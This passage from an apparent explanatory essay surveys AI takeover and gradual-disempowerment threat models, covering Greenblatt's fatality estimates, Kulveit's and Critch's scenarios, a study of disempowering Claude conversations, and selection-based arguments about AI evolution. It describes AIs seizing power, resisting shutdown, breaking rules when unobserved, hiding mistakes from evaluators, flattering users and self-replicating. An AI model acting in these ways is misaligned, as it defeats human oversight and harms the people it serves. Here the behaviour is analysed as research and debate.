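Even an AI with a motive to spare people might not act on it. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AIs. They would lose almost nothing from a month's delay if they all waited, but an AI that waited while its rivals did not could lose a great deal.

If two equally large AI economies each double in size every month, and one stops growing for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of the other, and its share of their combined total falls from a half to a third. If they double every year instead, the same pause lowers its share from 50% to about 48.6%. That loss of about 1.4 percentage points is still millions of times larger than a billionth.

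The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to protect Earth, but they could also agree to divide everything between themselves and leave people out. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expects one to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, a race is less likely to kill people, and their survival depends more on the winner's goals.

Impatience could have the same effect as a rival. Greenblatt's argument fails if the AI thinks a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of the total value. An AI with a fairly ordinary degree of impatience, valuing benefits 3% less for each year it has to wait, would lose about 0.25% of the total value from a month's delay. By sparing people, it would therefore give up about 2.5 million times more than a billionth. Greenblatt replies that very impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over and more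 willing to accept deals from people.

An AI might also be too weak to spare people safely. A superintelligence that controlled the whole planet could guard people using very few of its resources. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and leave people with less than a one in a billion chance of seriously inconveniencing it. A weaker AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it had no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back. The danger could be greater with several rogue AIs, since a pandemic might help one of them even if it harmed the others. But a weak AI is also more likely to need human workers, which would give it a reason to leave some people alive.

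Finally, the AI might care slightly about keeping people alive but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never do well at tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI capable of rebuilding a planet would probably do better, but he doesn't rule out extinction by neglect.

### Earth, shelters or copies

"Sparing people" could mean at least three things, and the cheaper ones leave less of human life intact.

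The AI could preserve Earth, with its oceans, farms and wildlife. This option would sacrifice the most resources because it limits industry on the planet, but Greenblatt still puts the sacrifice at probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI could instead boil the oceans and keep people in sealed shelters, which would use up less. Or it could scan people's brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take around a trillionth of its resources, or less.

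An AI that cared about us just enough to choose the option that used the fewest resources would have no reason to choose one that used more. It also might not save everyone. If it wanted only to prevent human extinction, keeping a few thousand people alive in a shelter would be enough, and everyone else could die.

People disagree about whether digital copies would count as survival. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they agree to become software, or would be content with it on reflection, and as dead if the AI does it to them against their will. On a stricter view, a copy is a new being with someone else's memories, and humanity would be extinct once the last human body died. If that view is right, an AI could kill everyone in the mistaken belief that their copies were the same people.

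### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 25% | 15% |
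| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

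0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The figure for industrial expansion depends most on the argument that keeping people alive would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive. He first estimates a 20% chance that this motive wouldn't be enough because of races, impatience or neglect. He then lowers that to 15% because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on us. This gives a 72% chance (85% × 85%) that the motive exists and is enough. He lowers the remaining 28% to about 25% because the AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He thinks everyone would die in a little over half of those cases.

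He expects few AIs to want people dead for its own sake. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with some strange preference about them, but he thinks it would probably settle on less specific goals after reflection. He is much less sure about the takeover itself, which he says could kill most people or almost nobody.

These numbers are subjective. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and his estimates have changed before. In the discussion under Soares's post, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then closer to a third, and later at about 20%.

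One reader agreed with the basic argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. He gave about 1% to preferences learned in training, 1% to trade with people in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of the reader's range, and keep the rest of the calculation the same, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity rises from about a quarter to nearly 90%.

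## How could people lose control without an AI takeover?

Greenblatt's estimates all begin with AI systems seizing power. In the displacement scenario, people lose control without a takeover. They keep their votes, property and legal rights, but these gradually stop having much effect.

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed version of this story in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they stop functioning if they treat people too badly. Even a dictator needs farmers, officials and soldiers, and has to keep them fed and reasonably loyal. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because no society has ever been without it.

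AI could remove this protection from the economy by doing people's jobs better and more cheaply. Firms that kept their staff would then lose business to competitors that used AI instead. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people wanted. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might grow richer while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy, or they might become too poor to meet their basic needs.

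Culture has depended on people too, since songs, religions and political ideas have needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would usually run out of followers. But if AI systems wrote most of what people read, chose what to show them and kept them company, an idea could spread widely even if it helped no one.

The state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. It also needs police and soldiers who will obey. Some governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, but an automated army might never refuse such an order.

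People now use each of these institutions to correct the others. They vote for governments that regulate companies, and they read newspapers that expose bad governments. This gets harder if all three stop depending on people at about the same time. Companies that make money from AI can lobby for looser rules. Those rules speed up automation, which leaves people with less money to campaign against it. If voters also get their news from AI, they may not learn that this is happening.

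Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. One AI might cut a firm's costs, another might help a ministry process claims, and a third might recommend videos that people enjoy. The researchers think the combined effect of such systems might eventually leave people unable even to keep themselves alive.

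### When a state stops living on wages

As an invented example, suppose a country taxes both wages and the profits of AI firms at 30%. At first, nearly all its revenue comes from wages. Then AI takes over most of the work, so total wages fall by four-fifths and the AI firms' profits grow tenfold. The government can choose between two projects, each costing $10 billion a year. Better healthcare would raise total wages by 8%, because healthier people work more. New power stations would raise the AI firms' profits by 8%.

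| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| AI firms' profits | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Tax from wages | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from AI firms | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| Wages' share of this revenue | 83% | 9% |
| Effect of the healthcare on the budget | gains $2 billion | loses $7.6 billion |
| Effect of the power stations on the budget | loses $7.6 billion | gains $14 billion |

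The government's revenue has risen from $180 billion to $330 billion, so it can afford the healthcare more easily than before. But the healthcare no longer pays for itself, while the power stations do.

People have also lost bargaining power. Before, a month-long general strike would have cost the government $12.5 billion in wage tax, about 7% of its annual revenue, and stopped most of the country's factories. Afterwards, it would cost $2.5 billion, less than 1%, and the robots would keep working. By contrast, if the AI firms threatened to move abroad, they would put 91% of the government's revenue at risk.

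*Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or other natural resources and depend much less on taxing their citizens. Many of these governments are unresponsive to their citizens, although some provide generous benefits to keep people content. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one, and still taxes wages heavily.

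Norway shows that a government's revenue doesn't determine how it treats people. Voters can demand healthcare that loses money, and politicians will provide it if they would otherwise lose their jobs. For people to lose control in the imaginary country, elections would have to weaken too. That could happen if AI systems drafted laws that nobody else could follow, or if an automated police force made it safe to ignore the result of an election. The change in revenue would give a government a motive to let this happen, but the government would still have to act on that motive.

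### Does any AI have to be misaligned?

Christiano (2019) had already described a similar future in *What failure looks like*. He argued that trial and error makes AI very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, which are often the ones people care about. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. If it tells an AI to reduce the number of reports, the AI may learn to hide the force's failures and intimidate people who complain.

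Christiano expected that people would at first notice such problems and fix them by choosing better measures or banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand, and they would need more AI to manage it. They would have to direct that AI with measurable goals too. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their AI advisers tricked them into thinking they had some influence over the world. Because people really would get richer for a time, they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

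The second half of the post describes something closer to a takeover. Some AI systems might want influence, either for its own sake or to achieve another goal, and behave well as long as that increased their influence. They might stop cooperating during a war or a natural disaster, when people could no longer recover from so many machines failing at once. The loss of control could also be quieter, with military leaders finding that an order they gave was not carried out.

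In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes people losing control mainly through competition. In his story, companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too quickly for human banks and regulators to follow. They sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they are doing harm, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. In one variant, some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or fall behind.

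Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company or fixing one AI would not stop the automation, because other companies would continue it. He would therefore try to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI safer.

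The obvious reply is that a company run by a well-behaved AI could automate everything, trade just as fast and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. It is unclear when such a company would turn against them. Critch's companies do turn against people, but he also describes their real objectives as opaque products of training. His story therefore seems to include some misalignment, even though he thinks fixing individual AIs might not be enough.

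Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a less orderly decline. Her "accumulative" risks include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. Each weakens society a little, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Chin similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, so a long series of modest harms can end in a sudden catastrophe. Critch's story differs from Kasirzadeh's in that the economy works extremely well until people can no longer survive in it.

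The writers disagree most about misalignment. Christiano described what might happen if developers never learned to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Many of the harms Kasirzadeh describes could come from AI that does what criminals or oppressive governments want. Kulveit and colleagues make the boldest claim, that people could lose control even if every AI followed its operator's wishes and no one meant any harm. If they are right, solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough to keep people in charge.

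### What happens in real conversations?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers counted people as disempowered to the extent that they believed something false, made value judgements that were not really their own or acted against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude did things like confirm a delusion, tell someone that their partner was a narcissist or write personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the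 potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

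The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted imaginary conspirators because of them. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, because people don't always return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out. Even a problem that occurs in only 0.076% of conversations would occur in 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily.

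To see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. They could not tell why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also rated these conversations positively more often than average, though not when they later regretted what they had done.

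This is good evidence that some people let a chatbot make personal decisions for them and like the result, but weak evidence that humanity is losing control, since someone who sends a bad message to an ex still has a job and a vote. The study also followed conversations, not people, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time. And it doesn't compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or self-help books, which can also confirm false beliefs and give bad advice.

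Statistics on jobs and AI use would test another part of the argument, but they can be misread. A firm can use AI in every department and still need all its staff, so rising adoption shows that firms rely more on AI without showing that they rely less on people. A fall in the hiring of young workers would be stronger evidence if it were concentrated in jobs that AI can do, though high interest rates or too much hiring in earlier years might still explain it. The significance of an AI company's claim that AI leads much of its research would depend on what the company counted as leading and how easily people could overrule the AI.

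The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would more directly measure how much a government depends on its people. In the imaginary country, it fell from 83% to 9%. A fall that large in a real country would be a serious warning, though researchers would also have to check whether the government had become less responsive to voters.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička cites past resistance to support the complaint that these scenarios leave out opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on AI use. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow much stronger, partly because many of the workers now threatened are highly skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

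Jedlička thinks AI could create two hostile camps, at least in countries that don't share the gains or protect people's roles. One would be people who work for AI companies or otherwise depend on them for a living, and the other would be people who have lost their jobs or their independence. The conflict might begin long before AI could replace everyone, because people act on what they expect. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point when these expectations become strong enough to change how AI develops. A prediction that AI will take over everyone's work might then help prevent that outcome.

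Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has a strong tradition of protecting workers, and the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. The United States has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. If countries differ this much, people may lose influence in some of them but not all.

The history of machine-breaking also supports the other side. The workers lost, and power looms and threshing machines spread. Jedlička acknowledges that these revolts often had only a brief direct effect, and that a failed uprising against AI could strengthen the people it was aimed at.

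A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Striking screenwriters won some limits on AI because studios could not yet make films without them. If AI could do their work, a strike would put little pressure on the studios. Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss open conflict and assume that AI-assisted security forces could prevent a revolution. That assumption is reasonable for a society that has already automated its police and army, but much less so for the years before that.

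People who are gradually losing influence may organise too late to win it back. Suppose they start with 100 points of influence and lose 4 every year. Once they organise, they can win back a tenth of whatever they still have each year. If they organise at 80 points, they can win back 8 a year, twice what they lose. If they wait until they have 30, they can win back only 3 a year and will keep losing influence. The break-even point is 40, which they would reach after 15 years without organising. These numbers are made up, but the same thing would happen whenever people's ability to resist depended on the influence they were losing.

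Slowing AI down in some countries wouldn't guarantee their safety either. Christiano predicts that countries that really slow AI down will soon fall behind economically and militarily. Their people would still govern themselves, but they might have to accept whatever terms neighbouring countries offered.

Jedlička argues persuasively that a smooth, worldwide slide is unlikely. He gives less reason to think resistance would succeed, and he doesn't claim it must. He accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. Events might follow their scenario for years before a revolution interrupted it.

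### Wouldn't loyal AI advisers warn people?

If every AI did what its user wanted, people would have excellent, honest advice on how to avoid losing control. A voter could ask whether a new law would make the government less accountable, and a minister could ask what would happen once AI firms paid most of the country's taxes. It seems strange that billions of people with such advice would drift into a future that almost none of them wanted.

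This is probably the best objection to the claim that people could lose control without any AI being misaligned. It works well against any version in which people lose control because they don't understand what is happening. It works less well if they understand perfectly but can't afford to stop. An adviser might correctly tell the head of a company that automation was making people powerless, but also that the company would go bankrupt if it alone refused to automate.

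People have the same problem with overfishing and climate change, and they sometimes solve it by agreeing on rules. Loyal advisers could help by drafting such agreements and checking that everyone kept to them. But companies and governments that stood to gain from a weaker agreement would have advisers too, and could probably afford better ones.

Advice can also weaken the person who takes it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of a person and an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment at time t as

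Disempowerment = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

Here V(alone) is how well the person could have done from the start without an adviser, and E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do on their actual path. Both are measured by the person's original goals. The more readily the person follows advice, the less they can achieve through choices that don't depend on it. This happens even though their goals stay the same and nobody restricts what they can do.

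The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that a single number describes how readily someone follows advice in every part of life. A benevolent adviser also lowers the disempowerment score, so a good enough one could leave the person better off overall. Relying on a loyal adviser can therefore be sensible, but the person will find it harder to cope if the adviser changes or disappears.

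In the Claude study, users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average, which is a worry because developers commonly use people's ratings to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores possible answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give better ones. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement. Giving it more answers to choose from did not make disempowering choices much more or less common.

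An adviser trained in this way might not tell people things they didn't want to hear. But then it would not be loyal in the sense the objection requires, because it would be putting its users' momentary approval ahead of their interests. Kulveit and colleagues can use this reply only if they weaken their boldest claim and accept that AI could be subtly misaligned.

### Could people take control back?

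Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of control as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. Critics doubt that the scenario Christiano describes, in which AI pursues easily measured goals, meets this test. Bad measures might produce bad policies for decades, but people could replace them unless something prevented it. The critics therefore suspect that the loss would be permanent only if AI systems actively sought power and resisted giving it up.

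Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, mostly AI systems, would oppose them. The researcher Carl Shulman commented under *What failure looks like* that the post could mislead readers into thinking such a future involved no robot armies. He wrote that any army that mattered by that stage would consist of robots, and people would be unable to defeat it. On this view, people could lose control gradually, but force would still keep them from regaining it.

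Loyal AIs would use that force only on somebody's orders. Critch imagines people asking their governments to shut down the automated companies, and the governments finding that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depended on them. Some of the resistance would come from people, who might have good reason to resist if the companies supplied their food and medicine.

This suggests a different ending from the one Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. If loyal AI stops most people from regaining power, the people it obeys still have some. Nearly everyone alive would have lost control, but humanity as a whole would not have. Those at the top would lose it too only if competition left them no real choice, because any owner or ruler who put human interests first would soon lose their position to one who didn't.

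## Does natural selection favour AI over people?

If owners who put people first lose their positions to owners who don't, they will become rarer, even if nobody wants this. This is selection among owners, and several writers expect the same process to shape AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), trace the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Lovelock also thought machines would arise by Darwinian evolution.

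The best-known modern version of this argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition will spread AI systems that gain influence and evade restraint, even if nobody designs them to do so.

### What selection requires

Natural selection doesn't depend on DNA, or even on living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

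- *Variation*: the members of a population differ from one another.
- *Inheritance*: new members tend to resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants leave more copies than others.

Inheritance is the easiest condition for AI to meet. A developer can copy a model exactly, or train a new one using the code, data and methods that worked last time. Hendrycks points out that some similarity between one generation and the next is enough.

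Variation is more controversial. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) claims that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", because a large model is a single block that cannot produce slightly different offspring by itself. Without new variation, selection makes a population more uniform. But developers can supply variation by training many versions of a model, and customers add more by giving their copies different instructions, tools and data.

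| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI models** | Yes, mostly because developers create it | Strong, since developers reuse code, data and methods | Developers and customers choose which models to release and use |
| **AI agents** (models that carry out tasks with tools) | Yes, in their instructions, tools and permissions | Strong, since users can copy a whole set-up | Users keep what works, and sometimes an automated test chooses |
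| **AI-run firms** | Little so far, because few such firms exist | Weak, since firms imitate one another only roughly | Firms mostly grow or shrink instead of producing offspring |

People do most of the selecting in AI development, and they select for things like usefulness, low cost and good test results. During training, an algorithm also adjusts a model's internal settings to improve its score. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection acts on these settings, on designs and on training methods, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Selection would not favour a chatbot that happened to "want" to stay switched on unless it also scored or sold better.

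*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes research systems that are the clearest current examples of selection. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. AlphaEvolve does something similar with computer programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all three of Lewontin's conditions within an experiment that people set up. It shows that selection can improve AI agents, but it gives no evidence that agents outside such experiments are evolving to escape human control.

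### How selfish traits could spread

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken developers' efforts to keep AI safe. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and it can also break the law when this is profitable and safe. It will tend to do better, so its owner will grow and other companies will copy it.

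Other traits could spread in the same way. An agent will probably stay in use longer if it persuades its overseers that an off switch makes it less reliable, or if it becomes essential to a power grid or a financial system. Such an agent doesn't need to care about its own survival. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This habit spread without any lion intending to spread its genes.

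Evolution also produces cooperation, especially between relatives and between animals that repay favours. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people from AI systems that had surpassed them in every way. He also expects AI to evolve much faster than living things, since an AI generation might last minutes while a human generation lasts decades.

Under instrumental convergence, an AI preserves itself because it works out that survival is useful. Selection doesn't require that reasoning, because AIs that behaved as if they wanted to survive would become more common. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry rejects Hendrycks's conclusion, though he calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

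Part of the difficulty is the word "selfish", which Hendrycks uses for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also applies the word to AIs that help create a company or infrastructure so complicated that only AIs can run it.

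By this standard, a spreadsheet that replaced a team of bookkeepers was arguably selfish too. Competition plausibly favours AI that takes over people's work, because employers want to save money. It is much harder to show that competition favours AI that lies to its owners or resists being switched off, because owners who notice such behaviour have good reason to get rid of the system.

### From 1% of the economy to half

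A simple example shows how quickly selection could change an economy. Imagine that AI-run firms produce 1% of all output and grow by 30% a year, while other firms produce the remaining 99% and grow by 3%. After t years, the AI-run firms' share is

1.30^t / (1.30^t + 99 × 1.03^t)

It reaches 50% when (1.30/1.03)^t = 99, which takes about 19.7 years. If the whole economy starts at 100, output changes as follows:

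| Year | AI-run firms | Other firms | AI-run firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 323 | 99% |

Over forty years, the other firms' share falls from 99% to less than 1%, yet their output more than triples. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats these two quantities separately, as population share and abundance. The other firms would probably lose political influence and be outbid for many things, but they would not disappear unless they also shrank in absolute terms. That could happen if the two groups competed for a limited supply of land or energy.

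The change would also be easy to miss at first. If x is the AI-run firms' share, its change in one year is

x(1 − x) × (1.30 − 1.03) / average growth factor

This is a simple case of the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads. The share rises by only 0.26 percentage points in the first year, but by 5.8 points in a year that begins with the two groups equal, because selection works fastest when both variants are common.

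Growth of 30% a year for forty years is hard to believe, since it would make this economy 364 times larger. The example also assumes that no firm changes sides, but the owners of an ordinary firm could see AI-run firms growing faster and put AI in charge of their own. If 5% of the other firms' output switched to AI control every year and then grew at 30%, AI-run firms would produce half of everything in less than seven years. In this case the other firms' output would fall, though nobody would have died and no firm would have gone out of business. Most of the early change would come from imitation, which can spread a new way of running a firm much faster than the failure of old firms can.

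### Is AI more like a wild animal or a dog?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions. Pedigree dogs also meet them, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting or what they select for. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly because people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding.

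Critics think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense includes breeding, and AI development clearly qualifies. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, with nobody choosing, which is the kind that reliably produces selfish creatures. The critics conclude that he can't show that AI meets the broad definition and then assume it will have the traits that blind selection produces.

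AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small, random changes. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so an AI system can inherit features from several lineages. Most importantly, people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself.

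*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also takes this view and concludes that AI is under pressure to be submissive, or even *sycophantic*, flattering users and telling them what they want to hear. This pressure counts against a violent takeover but fits gradual displacement rather well. In the study of Claude, users tended to prefer the conversations that could weaken their judgement. Selecting for traits people like can have bad consequences, as when breeding dogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

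Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill. Those systems would still count as domesticated, because the army would control which ones it copied.

#### Can a market be a good breeder?

Unlike a dog breeder, who can plan, the many buyers and sellers in a market may together produce something none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer thanks to regulation, better engineering and passengers' preference for safer airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its safety standards.

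They admit that AI differs from aircraft and reactors. It has many more uses, so regulators can't focus on a few well-understood ways it might fail. Even its makers often don't understand how it works. But they don't think either difference gives selfish AI an advantage.

The comparison with aircraft is reassuring about dangers that customers can see and that affect them personally, but less so about gradual displacement. A company that replaces its staff with AI gets the savings, while the loss of human influence is spread across society. Customers have no strong reason to punish that company, so regulators would have to act. This supports Hendrycks's worry about competition, though the displacement could happen even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

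### When would domestication end?

Domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own become *feral*. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would become feral too if they began copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. They agree with Hendrycks that such systems could pose a grave danger if they varied and competed with one another for many generations.

Two biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this danger deserves much more attention. Their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" (abstract in The Living Library) distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. In the second, AI might not have to wait for useful mutations, because it could work out what it needed to survive and find code to do it. Stuff compares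 this to *horizontal gene transfer*, in which bacteria pick up genes from one another.

Boudry objected that today's AI is nowhere near this stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that other researchers have already seen AI systems replicate without being explicitly told to, and copy themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability. For selection to take over, the copies would also have to survive outside human control and pass on their differences, and some would have to leave more copies than others. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, which shows that people can lose control of a system, but a feral population would take many generations of escaped copies to form.

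Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly. This is only mildly comforting, because parasites need living hosts, whereas a self-sufficient AI could do without people. Such an AI would be more like a new species competing for the same territory.

#### What breeders can't see

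Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people will have to judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a model fails catastrophically once in every million tasks, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

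Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing animals by their visible traits while knowing nothing about genes. That is true, but breeders had limited power to spread their mistakes. A dangerous dog might hurt a few people before its owner noticed, whereas a developer can release millions of copies of a dangerous model at once.

A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread because the deception works. Boudry thinks a language model's lies are different, because whether they succeed has no effect on how the model is copied after release. He and Friederich also suspect that stories about an AI hiding its selfishness from its developers are circular, since the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it.

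In Harris's model, AIs design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each design gets. He shows that if deceiving human evaluators gets an AI more resources than its real ability would alone, evolution will select for both ability and deception.

In an invented example, an honest AI design does work worth 80 points, and evaluators give it 80. A second design does work worth 78, but it hides some of its mistakes, so evaluators give it 83. They devote more computing power to the second design, and its successors inherit the habit. This happens as long as hiding mistakes raises the score and evaluators don't notice, even if neither the design nor its makers intend it.

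Harris therefore suggests rewarding AIs for their results on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement. That would help only if the tasks measured the right thing. In Lo and Zhao's model, each member of a population chooses between two actions, and only those whose action suits the conditions reproduce. If the first action is right 80% of the time, the population grows fastest when 80% of its members choose it. An evaluator who mistakenly rewards a fifty-fifty split lowers the growth factor by about 18% in a typical generation. Trying more variants each time only brings the population to the wrong split sooner, even as its measured performance improves.

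In their model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because members better suited to the real conditions leave more offspring. But this may take a long time, and selection favours whatever spreads best, which may not be what people wanted.

#### If AIs choose their successors

AIs might eventually make all these decisions themselves. Boudry and Friederich argue that even then, selection wouldn't be blind, because a superintelligence could plan its own evolution far better than people have ever planned theirs. They see no reason it would leave its future to chance.

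They are probably right, but AIs would then be doing the selecting, as people do when they domesticate animals. Whether people survived would depend on the AIs' goals, which is also the central question in the takeover scenario. If there were many AIs, competition might also constrain them as much as it constrains companies today. An AI might foresee that giving its successor fewer scruples would be bad for everyone, and do it anyway because a rival was about to do the same.

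Evolution wouldn't necessarily make these AIs more successful either. In Harris's model, fitness can fall from one generation to the next, even to zero, because an AI may design poor successors. Fitness is certain to approach the highest reachable level only under extra assumptions, including that it has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

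### Could people and AI become one organism?

A few biologists have suggested that people and AI might merge instead of competing. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that the two could function as a single "evolutionary individual", on which selection acts as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that led to the complex cells of animals and plants, but calls the idea still speculative.

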